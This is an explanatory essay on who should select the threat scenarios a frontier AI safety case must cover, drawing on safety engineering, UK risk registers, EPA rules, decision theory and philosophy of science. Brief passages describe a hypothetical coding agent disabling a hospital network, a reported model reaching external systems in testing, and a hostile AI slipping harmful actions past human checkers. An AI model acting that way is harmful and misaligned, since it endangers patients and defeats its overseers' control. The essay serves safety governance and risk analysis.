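# Who should decide which threat scenarios a safety case must cover

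## What does it mean for a safety case to cover a threat scenario?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and offshore platforms, railways, chemical plants and military aircraft followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Older safety regulation mostly accepted a design if it met specified rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to examine whether a system as a whole was safe. With a safety case, the company itself must argue that the whole system is safe. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks the argument, and a board or a regulator decides. Buhl, Sett and colleagues add in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that the system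 counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

Since 2024, researchers and companies have tried to apply safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety case has to be about particular dangers. A threat scenario describes a course of events by which a system could lead to serious harm, whether through attack, misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. For example, a small group without a trained biologist might use a chatbot to grow and release a pathogen. Each scenario rests on a threat model, the set of assumptions about who or what acts, with which resources, by which route, and with what harm. If the group included a trained virologist, the threat model would change, and so would the evidence the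 developer needs.

The scope of a safety case is the list of threat scenarios it must answer, together with those it is allowed to leave out. A case covers a scenario when the scenario is on the list and the argument gives reasons, with evidence, for thinking the risk from it low enough. (Usage varies. Buhl and colleagues use "scope" for the conditions under which a case holds, such as who has access to the model and for how long. Other writers say "threat model" where this terminology has "threat scenario".)

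Judging whether a risk is "low enough" requires a standard, such as a risk threshold, which is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm, above which a risk is unacceptable or needs further action. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment window, the period during which the system operates before a fresh assessment. Such probabilities are hard to estimate for AI, so Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use stand-ins. The usual one is a capability threshold, a level of AI model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, set two, High and Critical. Somebody has to think of a harmful use before deciding which ability to measure, so a capability threshold already presupposes a scenario.

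### Where the list enters an AI safety case

Clymer and colleagues set out six steps for building a safety case, modelled on an older engineering technique for examining how each part of a system could fail. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have since built directly on their framework.

In step 1, the developer describes the system it wants to deploy and to whom. This "macrosystem" consists of all the models, the software around them and the people who run them. For example, the developer might want to give 1,000 test users access through a chat window.

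The claim that the macrosystem "won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so Step 2 breaks it into specific outcomes that must not happen. Clymer and colleagues' examples include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers and AI systems developing weapons of mass destruction. The developer can split each outcome further. For example, keeping the weights on the servers requires, among other things, that outsiders do not steal them without meaningful help from AI systems. The rest of the case argues that the listed outcomes will not occur, so it does not address any outcome left off the list.

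In step 3, the developer justifies assumptions about the setting, for example that companies with permission to retrain the model will keep to the terms of service. Once a reviewer accepts that assumption, the analysis no longer covers customers who break the terms. In step 4, the developer divides the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to study, such as one model together with a filter that monitors its outputs. In step 5, they identify ways each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and argue that the probability is acceptably low. In step 6, they do the same for subsystems acting together. Clymer and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen, such as many copies of a model launching cyberattacks at once, and note that their list is not comprehensive.

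Scenarios are therefore chosen at more than one point. Step 2 fixes the outcomes, step 3 removes some actors, and steps 5 and 6 fix the routes. The definition of catastrophe, which comes before step 1, already excludes smaller harms. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

They acknowledge that the search for routes will be incomplete. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, is unlikely to think of every strategy, so the developer must show that the team is "sufficiently competitive" with real users and with the AI systems themselves at finding strategies. This test is demanding, but a reviewer could try to apply it. Their account of step 2 has no comparable test. It describes a decomposition that ends in a list of outcomes, but doesn't explain how anyone would know that the list is long enough.

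### How safety engineers find hazards

Engineers in established safety fields have been making such lists for longer. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, take their vocabulary from an international standard, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They treat "hazardous event" as the nearest equivalent to what AI researchers call a threat model.

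Engineers first describe the system and its context and identify the hazards. They then try to eliminate each hazard, by changing the design if they can. If they can't eliminate it, they reduce its likelihood or severity. For example, a nuclear plant that can't do without a hazardous chemical gives protective equipment to the workers who handle it. Some risk always remains, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Engineers use a hazard log to track what still needs attention. They develop the safety argument from this process and return to the list of hazards throughout the system's life. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the same order, in which engineers first list the hazards and the pathways to them, then often divide the argument by hazard and pathway.

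According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), AI developers' published frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to start at deployment. The developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. That would be unacceptable in aerospace, because an engine is safe as a result of design decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. They point out that Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions and mention training only as a possible extension.

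This is fair to Clymer and colleagues, though their "deployment" includes use inside the company. It is less fair to the field as a whole. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document that developers should begin during design and update after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the treatment brief. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wanted the argument ideally to bound the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

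A safety case's starting point affects its scope, because a case about releasing a model has no natural place for harm the model does before release. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had described risk processes for externally deployed models and, only in some cases, for internally deployed ones.

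Practice has since moved towards the York position. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be a requirement before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Those guidelines had the opposite gap, since they covered reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

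### A convincing case with a scenario missing

Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, to business customers for one year. The risk threshold is Clymer and colleagues' 0.1%. The safety case lists three scenarios: a novice uses the agent to make a biological weapon, criminals use it to bring down a power grid, and thieves steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. The company does excellent work on all three, and the true probability of catastrophe from each is 0.02%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

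1 − (1 − 0.0002)³ ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%.

That is comfortably under the limit, and the reviewer approves the release.

Nobody listed a fourth scenario, in which the agent, while doing an ordinary task for an honest customer, breaks into other organisations' computers and disables a hospital network on a catastrophic scale. Suppose that its true probability is 0.5%. The chance of catastrophe from any of the four is then

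1 − (1 − 0.0002)³ × (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0056, or 0.56%,

which is more than five times the limit. Every number in the approved case was correct.

The safety case may never state one of the premises it depends on. Even if each of these three scenarios has a probability of 0.02%, it follows that the system's total risk is below 0.1% only if we also assume that no other scenario adds much. With that premise, the argument is logically valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. But the added premise is false here, so the system can be unsafe even though the argument is valid.

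Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers to check whether the subclaims together imply the objective and whether the evidence supports each subclaim. A strict reviewer would notice the missing premise and ask for it. The company would then add a sentence stating that the three scenarios account for nearly all the risk, which would make the argument valid. But the evidence on bioweapons, power grids and stolen weights doesn't show whether that sentence is true. More testing of those scenarios would make everyone more confident without changing the 0.5%. The rule that a system counts as unsafe until proven otherwise does not help much, because in practice the company meets the burden of proof one listed scenario at a time.

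Clymer and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that safety arguments often leave out important threat models and that evaluators may not notice. They cite a similar concern in Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, so the problem can arise even in a mature industry. They propose a "risk case", in which outside experts would argue that the system is dangerous. The risk case would get at least as much expert effort as the developer's safety case, and the evaluator would hear both sides, as in a trial.

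Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This history is a reason for caution about the format, but it doesn't solve Leveson's problem. The two sides disagree less about that problem than they seem to, because in continuous hazard identification, which Feakins and colleagues prefer, people also look for dangers outside the finished argument.

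A more modest remedy is to make developers write down which scenarios they left out and why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades company frameworks partly on this, and gave one framework 10% on the criterion because it omitted loss of control and automated AI research without explanation. Such a check can catch an omission only if somebody other than the developer has already identified the missing scenario. Buhl and colleagues also consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually for systems this general, so somebody has to choose which ones to include.

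### Selection, acceptance and assessment

The example contains three decisions that people often treat as one. Selection is deciding which scenarios the case must consider, acceptance is deciding how much risk from them is tolerable, and assessment is deciding whether the evidence shows that the risk is that low. The company in the example failed at selection and did the rest well. It could just as easily have failed at assessment, by listing all four scenarios but relying on a weak test, or at acceptance, by passing a sound test against a risk limit that was far too high.

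How much turns on acceptance is clear from the thresholds in the literature. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year. The three listed scenarios, at 0.06%, pass Clymer and colleagues' limit and exceed this one about 6,000 times over, on identical evidence. (Both figures are illustrations, and the two definitions of harm differ somewhat.)

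In established practice, it is fairly clear who assesses a safety case and who accepts the remaining risk. Buhl and colleagues note that the regulator, where there is one, typically sets the objectives. Reviewers judge the argument and evidence, and the risk owner accepts the risk that remains. In Britain, the risk owner works to the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Who selects the threat scenarios is less settled. Nuclear security is unusual because the regulator specifies the attack a plant must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. For AI, Feakins and colleagues expect developers to identify the hazards, but they leave open who should decide which types of hazard count if a regulator is to evaluate the case.

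The choice of scenarios also depends on the risk threshold and on which scenarios can be tested. A scenario with a probability of one in a million is negligible if the limit is 0.1%, but exceeds a limit of one in ten million by itself, so a stricter threshold calls for a longer list. A scenario that nobody knows how to test is hard to include, which tends to shorten the list. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made measurability one of its five criteria for tracking a capability. Because the risks add up, each added scenario also brings the total closer to a fixed threshold. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has a reason to keep the list short, and AI developers usually write their own lists.

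## How do planners choose between plausible and worst-case assumptions?

A planner who lists threat scenarios also has to decide how bad to make each one, and how unlikely an event must be before leaving it out. An AI developer could assume that a student working alone will misuse its model, or that a government laboratory with a hundred staff will. A worst-case assumption uses the most harmful value anyone thinks possible, whatever its probability. A plausible assumption is limited to values that the evidence makes likely enough to plan for, and people disagree about where that limit is.

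Five rules for making this choice recur in emergency planning, chemical safety and decision theory, and they can give different answers to the same problem. Suppose a government faces three unrelated scenarios:

- A has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year and would kill 10 people.
- B has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill 10,000 people.
- C has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance and would kill 10 million people.

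The government can't afford to prepare fully for all of them.

### A frequency cut-off

The simplest rule is to include every scenario whose annual probability is at least some fixed cut-off and ignore the rest. Dutch flood standards also start from an annual probability, though they vary it from place to place.

The British government uses a cut-off in its National Security Risk Assessment, a survey of the emergencies the country might face. Official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) generally requires evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event will happen in the next year, though deliberate attacks can qualify by a different test. Under the 1 in 100,000 cut-off, A and B stay on the list and C comes off.

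A probability cut-off is easy to apply and stops planners from spending time on remote possibilities. But it ignores how bad the event would be. C would come off the list whether it killed 10 million people or everybody. The British guidance has a separate test for impact, but this only removes risks whose impact is too small. It doesn't lower the probability cut-off for very large harms.

The result also depends on how finely planners divide the scenarios. Ten versions of an accident, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance, all fall below the British cut-off, although together they have about a 1 in 50,000 chance and would be above it. The guidance partly deals with this by asking departments for generic scenarios that represent a type of risk. It also lets departments leave out a risk if there is too little evidence to assess it, so they can omit a poorly understood danger as well as a negligible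 one, though officials keep such risks "under review".

Planners are also allowed to leave out a risk if its impact resembles that of a more likely one. This makes sense for emergency response, because a hospital needs the same beds whatever caused the injuries. It would be a bad rule for a safety case, because two routes to the same harm may need different safeguards.

Small probabilities are also easy to get wrong. The guidance converts 1 in 100,000 into 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%. A reader who applied the printed percentage would use a cut-off of 1 in 10 million and keep C.

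### The reasonable worst case

Once a risk is on the British list, officials must choose which version of it to plan for, since a flood can cover a street or a region. They use a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which accompanies the public version of the assessment, defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

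Planners have no formula for choosing between plausible and worst-case assumptions. The department responsible for the risk drafts a scenario from intelligence reports, data and historical precedent, and experts from government, industry, charities and universities challenge it. Officials then score the scenario's likelihood and impact. For river flooding, they assume a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, and they estimate the chance of this at between 5% and 25% over five years.

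One reason for every department to describe a challenging but plausible case is consistency. Otherwise, someone might compare the best case for floods with the worst case for power cuts. The scenarios are not forecasts, and the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) stresses this about its own.

The weak point is the word "reasonable", which implies a probability cutoff without specifying it. Two experts could agree on everything known about floods and still disagree about which extremes to exclude. Scoring the likelihood afterwards helps only a little, because the scale is coarse. Over five years, A has about a 4.9% chance of occurring, which puts it in the middle band. B has about a 0.05% chance and C about 0.0005%. Both would go in the lowest band, which covers anything under 0.2%, although B is about 100 times as likely as C.

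A single scenario can also narrow attention to one version of the danger, as critics said of British pandemic planning after Covid-19. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which drew lessons from a review of the assessment's method, recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty. Since that review, the National Risk Register has included variations on the reasonable worst case where they require different planning, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*.

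### Paired scenarios

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires companies that handle certain quantities of listed toxic or flammable substances to describe a worst-case release. For all but the lowest-risk processes, they must also describe a more likely one.

The worst case is close to a recipe. The company takes the greatest amount of the substance held in a single vessel or pipe. If it is a toxic gas, the company assumes that all of it escapes in 10 minutes, so the release rate is

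total quantity ÷ 10 per minute.

A tank holding 50,000 kg would release 5,000 kg a minute. The company then calculates how far the cloud would travel before its concentration falls to a level set in the rule. For a toxic liquid, it must assume the highest daily maximum temperature of the past three years. It may count passive protection that would survive the accident, such as a wall around the tank, but not a sprinkler or an automatic valve that has to operate at the right moment. J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program* (2022) reproduces these provisions.

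Nobody has to estimate a probability, and the company has little room to argue for a mild worst case. The result also affects which legal requirements apply. The EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed* explains that a process can qualify for the lightest requirements only if its worst-case release would not affect any place where the public might be exposed.

For the alternative scenario, the company must choose one that is more likely than the worst case but would still reach beyond the site, if one exists. The text reproduced by FindLaw gives split hoses, leaking welds and overfilled vessels as examples. In this scenario, the company can take sprinklers and valves into account if they would still work. It must also consider its own accidents over the previous five years. Emergency services therefore see both the worst case and a scenario they are more likely to face.

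Presenting only two cases leaves out everything in between and doesn't establish how much to spend on each. In the illustration, a planner could present C as the worst case and A as the alternative, leaving out B.

An accident could be worse than the EPA's official worst case. The basic calculation covers only one vessel, but an earthquake or a saboteur could open several at once. The company can also factor in its own limits on how full it keeps the tank, which assumes that its staff follow them. The official worst case therefore includes some plausible assumptions, which the EPA fixed in advance.

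### Expected harm

A planner can instead multiply the probability of each scenario by its harm and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

In the illustration, A contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year (0.01 × 10), B contributes 1 and C contributes 10. The planner then spends money where it removes the most expected harm. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Risk Index similarly includes an estimate of the average annual loss from each natural hazard. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the index combines disaster losses with measures of social vulnerability and community resilience.

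This makes the frequency cut-off look very bad. A government that ignored everything rarer than 1 in 100,000 would keep two of the three scenarios but discard C, which accounts for 10 of the 11.1 expected deaths a year, or about 90% of the expected harm.

But that conclusion depends on C's probability. Suppose the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, while A and B stay the same.

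| Annual chance of C | Expected deaths from C | Total for A, B and C | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 1.2 | about 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 11.1 | about 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,001.1 | about 99.9% |

In the top row, the cut-off discards very little. In the bottom row, C passes the cut-off and swamps everything else.

We can't tell from experience which row is right. If C's annual chance were 1 in 10,000, the probability of it never happening in a thousand years would be about 90%. At 1 in a million, the probability would be 99.9%, and at 1 in 100 million it would be 99.999%. Even a perfect thousand-year record without C would therefore barely favour one row over another, and the records for a new technology cover a few years at most. Planners can model how C might come about, but then they need a probability for each step, and some of those will be guesses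 too.

Officials can sometimes make a decision without an exact estimate. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when officials can put bounds on what they don't know. His example is a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead even if nobody can say which figure in the range is most likely.

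The same method works for B and C. If a given sum of money could eliminate either one, eliminating C would save more expected lives as long as its annual chance was above 1 in 10 million. Officials would only need to know whether the chance was above that figure. With the hundredfold error in the table, they couldn't tell, because the range runs down to 1 in 100 million. If they could confidently narrow the error to a factor of five, they would choose C.

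Expected harm is the only one of the five rules that fully accounts for both probability and severity. It typically fails by treating invented probabilities the same as well-measured ones, so anyone who can change the estimate for C can shift the whole budget.

### Maximin

Maximin is a decision rule that does not use probabilities. The planner picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If u(a, s) is the value of option a in scenario s, the planner chooses the a with the largest minimum of u(a, s) over all s.

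Suppose the government can prevent only one of the three scenarios. If it prevents A or B, the worst that can still happen is C, with 10 million deaths. If it prevents C, the worst is B, with 10,000 deaths. A government following maximin would therefore prevent C, even if C's chance were one in a trillion.

That sounds absurd, but the defenders of maximin don't recommend it for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example, which Sunstein quotes, in which one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the shooting is, taking the $50 option seems sensible. In 2006 Gardiner took three conditions from John Rawls's work on justice and argued that maximin is a good rule when they all hold:

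1. There are no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that those people could hardly accept.

Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good candidates for the rule. Sunstein says the crops example now looks badly out of date.

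Maximin needs the realism requirement because someone can always describe a worse disaster than the one a planner has prepared for, and under the rule the planner must then prepare for that one instead. Excluding unrealistic threats solves this problem, but calling a threat unrealistic is a judgment about its probability, and the first condition was that nobody could make such judgments. Sunstein notices this puzzle and suggests that we might sometimes know that a probability is trivial without knowing much else about it. This seems right, but it means that a workable version of maximin contains a frequency cut-off, usually an unstated one.

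Cost is a more practical objection. When precautions cost almost nothing, everyone agrees to take them, so the rule is hardly needed. In real disputes they tend to be expensive, and the second condition fails. Gardiner replies that, in the case of climate change, stabilising emissions would be manageable for the world economy. Sunstein finds it implausible that regulators should care little about higher energy prices and the poverty they could cause. He argues similarly that eliminating the worst cases in AI would also mean losing very large gains in health, safety and wealth. Precautions that are cheap individually also become expensive in total if a thousand hazards each require one.

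Money spent on C also can't be spent on A and B, which are more likely. And precautions can themselves have disastrous outcomes. In an essay published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle, the broader idea that one should guard against harm before it is proven, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Defenders of maximin can reply that their rule compares the worst outcomes of all the options, including the precaution. But this reply works only if planners can tell which worst outcome is worse, and a determined critic can usually imagine a catastrophe on either side.

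Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid any chance of a loss. Sunstein replies that this assumes there are probabilities, and maximin is for cases where there are none. The objection he takes most seriously is that such cases are rare, since regulators can often say, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe lies between 1% and 5%. But he thinks some do exist, including some we are living with.

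He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we lose by guarding against it. Neither question requires probabilities. If a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year, or at worst a net loss of $10 million, a planner following maximin would ban it. Most people would allow it, because the loss is tolerable and the possible gain is large. If the worst case were many deaths and the gain were small, they would probably ban it. These questions are more useful than maximin alone, though they require the planner to compare very different kinds of harm.

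Planners may favour worst cases for different reasons. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who decide pessimistically because they can't assign precise probabilities from people who give worse outcomes extra weight even when they can. Better data would change the first group's recommendations more than the second's.

Sunstein (2020) notes in *Maximin* that the maximin rule has played no formal role in American regulation, although American environmental law did require officials to consider the worst case for a while. Cryptography comes closer to using the rule, as described below.

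### The American environmental rule

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw these statements, adopted a rule for cases where an agency lacked important information and couldn't reasonably get it. The agency had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. (Fogleman's *Worst Case Analyses* dates the rule's first appearance to 1977.) An agency considering a new oil port, for example, might have to describe what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo.

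This was much weaker than maximin. The agency had to describe the worst case, but it could then approve the project anyway.

Agencies still resented the time and expense, and critics complained that the analyses overemphasised speculative harms. The Council withdrew the rule in 1986. The replacement rule required agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harms using generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis was supported by credible evidence and was not pure conjecture.

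The federal appeals court for the western states continued to require worst-case analyses. One case concerned a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, an unspoiled mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service had compared five levels of development in a study of almost 150 pages. The court ruled that if the Service couldn't get enough information for a reasoned assessment of the impact, it had to analyse the worst case.

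In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the Act requires agencies to inform themselves before acting, but does not require a worst-case analysis when they face uncertainty. It also held that the Council was entitled to change its rule and had good reason to, given the criticism and the risk of distorting decisions by "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

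On 24 March 1989, while the Court was preparing its opinion, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil, overwhelming efforts to contain it. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes the irony of the timing. The spill is weaker evidence for the old rule than it looks, because tankers had run aground before and an agency could also have analysed a large spill under the new 1986 rule. It does show that an event can be unlikely in any one place and year without being speculative. The 1986 rule allowed for this distinction but left the agency to decide what counted as credible evidence.

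### Why attackers make frequencies unreliable

Most of the examples so far have been accidents and natural hazards. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can choose the time, target and method, and look for whatever the defenders missed.

If a building has 100 doors and ten are unlocked, someone who tries one door at random has a 10% chance of getting in. Locking nine of the ten cuts that chance to 1%, but a burglar with time to try every door still gets in. Each additional lock reduces the risk from a random attempt, while the burglar is kept out only if every door is locked.

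The record of past attacks is also a poor guide to future ones. A site may have escaped attack because nobody wants to attack it, or because its defences deter people, in which case relaxing them would make an attack more likely. If attackers learn that a site can withstand five people, they can bring six. And a new tool can quickly give many people an ability that few had before.

For these reasons, the British guidance also allows planners to list an attack without a 1 in 100,000 chance if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country is vulnerable to it. The UK government assesses malicious risks over two years rather than five, because they change faster. Officials still estimate a likelihood score for each of these risks, but they base it more on intelligence about people than on a count of past events.

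In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says he thinks worst-case assumptions make sense when something is "optimizing against" you, meaning that it is searching for a way to beat your defences. If an AI system with harmful goals proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, the system will probably find a harmful action that they miss. This is true even if only a small fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, because the system isn't picking at random.

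However, Shlegeris warns that AI researchers often apply this reasoning to situations with no adversary. Training an AI system is one such situation. If half of the systems that training might produce were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The proportion of safe systems therefore matters, even though the danger being considered is a hostile AI. A safety case may need both kinds of reasoning, one to assess how likely training is to produce a hostile AI and the other to assess what that AI would do.

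Cryptographers make pessimistic assumptions for a different reason: to find general solutions. When they invented ways for strangers to communicate privately, they assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message, though they didn't believe this was usually true. A method that works against such an eavesdropper also works against weaker ones, while a method designed for an occasional eavesdropper may fail against a constant one. If no method had worked, they would have learned that they needed some other way of keeping eavesdroppers out. Since the assumption is meant to help find a general solution, its being unlikely isn't much of an objection.

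Worst-case assumptions work well in cryptography partly because, once someone has found a good encryption method, a phone can easily run it billions of times. By contrast, guards, locked laboratories and restrictions on an AI model impose a burden every day, and the burden grows with the strength of the attacker they have to stop. Cryptographers also limit how powerful an attacker they assume. Most modern encryption is secure only against an attacker with a realistic amount of computing power, because someone with unlimited power could try every key.

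## Is the choice technical or political?

Cryptographers can defend the limit they set on an attacker with facts about how fast computers run. Most limits on a threat scenario need more than that. Deciding whether a safety case should cover a scenario involves four questions:

1. Can it happen, and how likely is it?
2. How much evidence do we need before it counts?
3. How much protection is it worth?
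4. Whose duty is it to guard against it?

The earlier example left out a scenario in which a coding agent doing an ordinary job disables a hospital network. Whether the agent can do this is a question of fact, which researchers could test by building a copy of such a network and letting the agent work near it.

Suppose the AI system breaks in once in 500 trials, after someone gives it unusually vague instructions. Is that enough evidence to put the scenario on the list? The company loses time and money if it investigates a danger that isn't real, but patients may die if it ignores a real one. We can't learn from the trials how to weigh those mistakes against each other.

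Engineers might then find that a monitoring system costing $20 million a year would prevent nine in ten of these break-ins. Whether that protection is worth the cost is a value judgment. The company might also argue that hospitals should secure their own networks. Facts such as who could prevent the harm most cheaply are relevant, but someone still has to decide whose duty it is.

Facts can therefore settle the first question, at least in principle, and inform the other three. The question of how much protection a scenario is worth concerns acceptance, while the others mostly concern selection. People often treat these questions as one. An engineer who calls a scenario "unrealistic" may mean that it can't happen, that nobody has shown it can, or that preventing it is someone else's job.

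### The Red Book

American regulators' standard way of separating facts from values comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. At the time, agencies were fighting with industry over which chemicals cause cancer, and critics suspected officials of fitting the science to the regulations they wanted.

The 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* separated risk assessment, the work of estimating a danger, from risk management, the work of deciding what to do about it. The National Academies later summarised risk assessment in four steps. Scientists find out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people are exposed to, then combine the results into a description of the risk. Risk managers weigh that description against costs, legal requirements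 and public concerns.

The Red Book called for a clear distinction between risk assessment and risk management, but said the same agency could carry out both. The committee rejected the idea of moving risk assessment into a separate organisation, although people often remember the report as a call to separate scientists from officials.

The committee also recognised that assessors have to make choices that the science doesn't settle. Suppose rats get tumours at a high dose and people are exposed to a dose a thousand times lower. The assessor has to choose a curve to estimate the risk at the lower dose, and decide whether benign tumours count. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It wanted agencies to write guidelines for them, so that officials wouldn't make them separately for each chemical.

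Of the four questions, risk assessment covers whether the harm can happen, and risk management covers how much protection it warrants. How much evidence is enough doesn't fit neatly into either, and proposals to separate technical from political work in AI auditing have trouble with the same question.

### Questions that science can't answer

Scientists can't always answer even the first question. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can put to science but that science can't answer. One example in *Science and trans-science* (Weinberg, 1972) is whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations. Detecting the tiny increase he had in mind with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. Another is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Measuring it directly might require running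 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

Weinberg thought scientists still had a role in these debates, which included saying where the science ended. Beyond that point, he thought they had less claim to settle the matter without the public.

*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that had published his essay of the same title, pointed out that he had mixed questions that scientific methods inherently can't answer with questions that scientists don't yet know enough to answer. In a safety case, if nobody has yet tested whether an AI agent can take over a power station's controls, a regulator can demand the test and wait. Waiting for more research won't help much with the question of what people will want to dig up in 8,000 years.

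### Can scientists just report the probability?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgments. He reasoned that accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, but evidence never completely proves one, so the scientist must judge whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

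In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that the scientist's job is to say how probable a hypothesis is, not to accept it, and that the people who have to act on it should decide what to do. The same finding may be relevant to many decisions, and a mistake would do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard for accepting it would suit them all.

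This works well when everyone agrees on the probability. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and would prevent a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. If officials compare expected costs, they should buy it when

p > cost ÷ damage = $10 million ÷ $10 billion = 1 in 1,000,

where p is the annual probability of the disaster. Scientists supply p, and officials decide how to value the damage, including any deaths.

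Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, and could be wrong about that too. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 70% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence. But an official needs a report, and someone has to decide what to put in it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion on roughly these grounds. She argues that science advisers can't in practice avoid value judgments, because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

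Heather Douglas's answer, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), concerns how scientists arrive at the probability in the first place. She examined studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists examined rat liver slides from one of these studies on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it harmless risks poisoning people. Researchers face a similar trade-off when they choose a statistical test or a dose curve. An official who later receives a single probability can't see those choices or undo them.

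Douglas thinks values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a chemical to be safe is no evidence that it is. In her thesis, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, she concluded that nobody can claim the risk assessment half of the Red Book's scheme is value-free.

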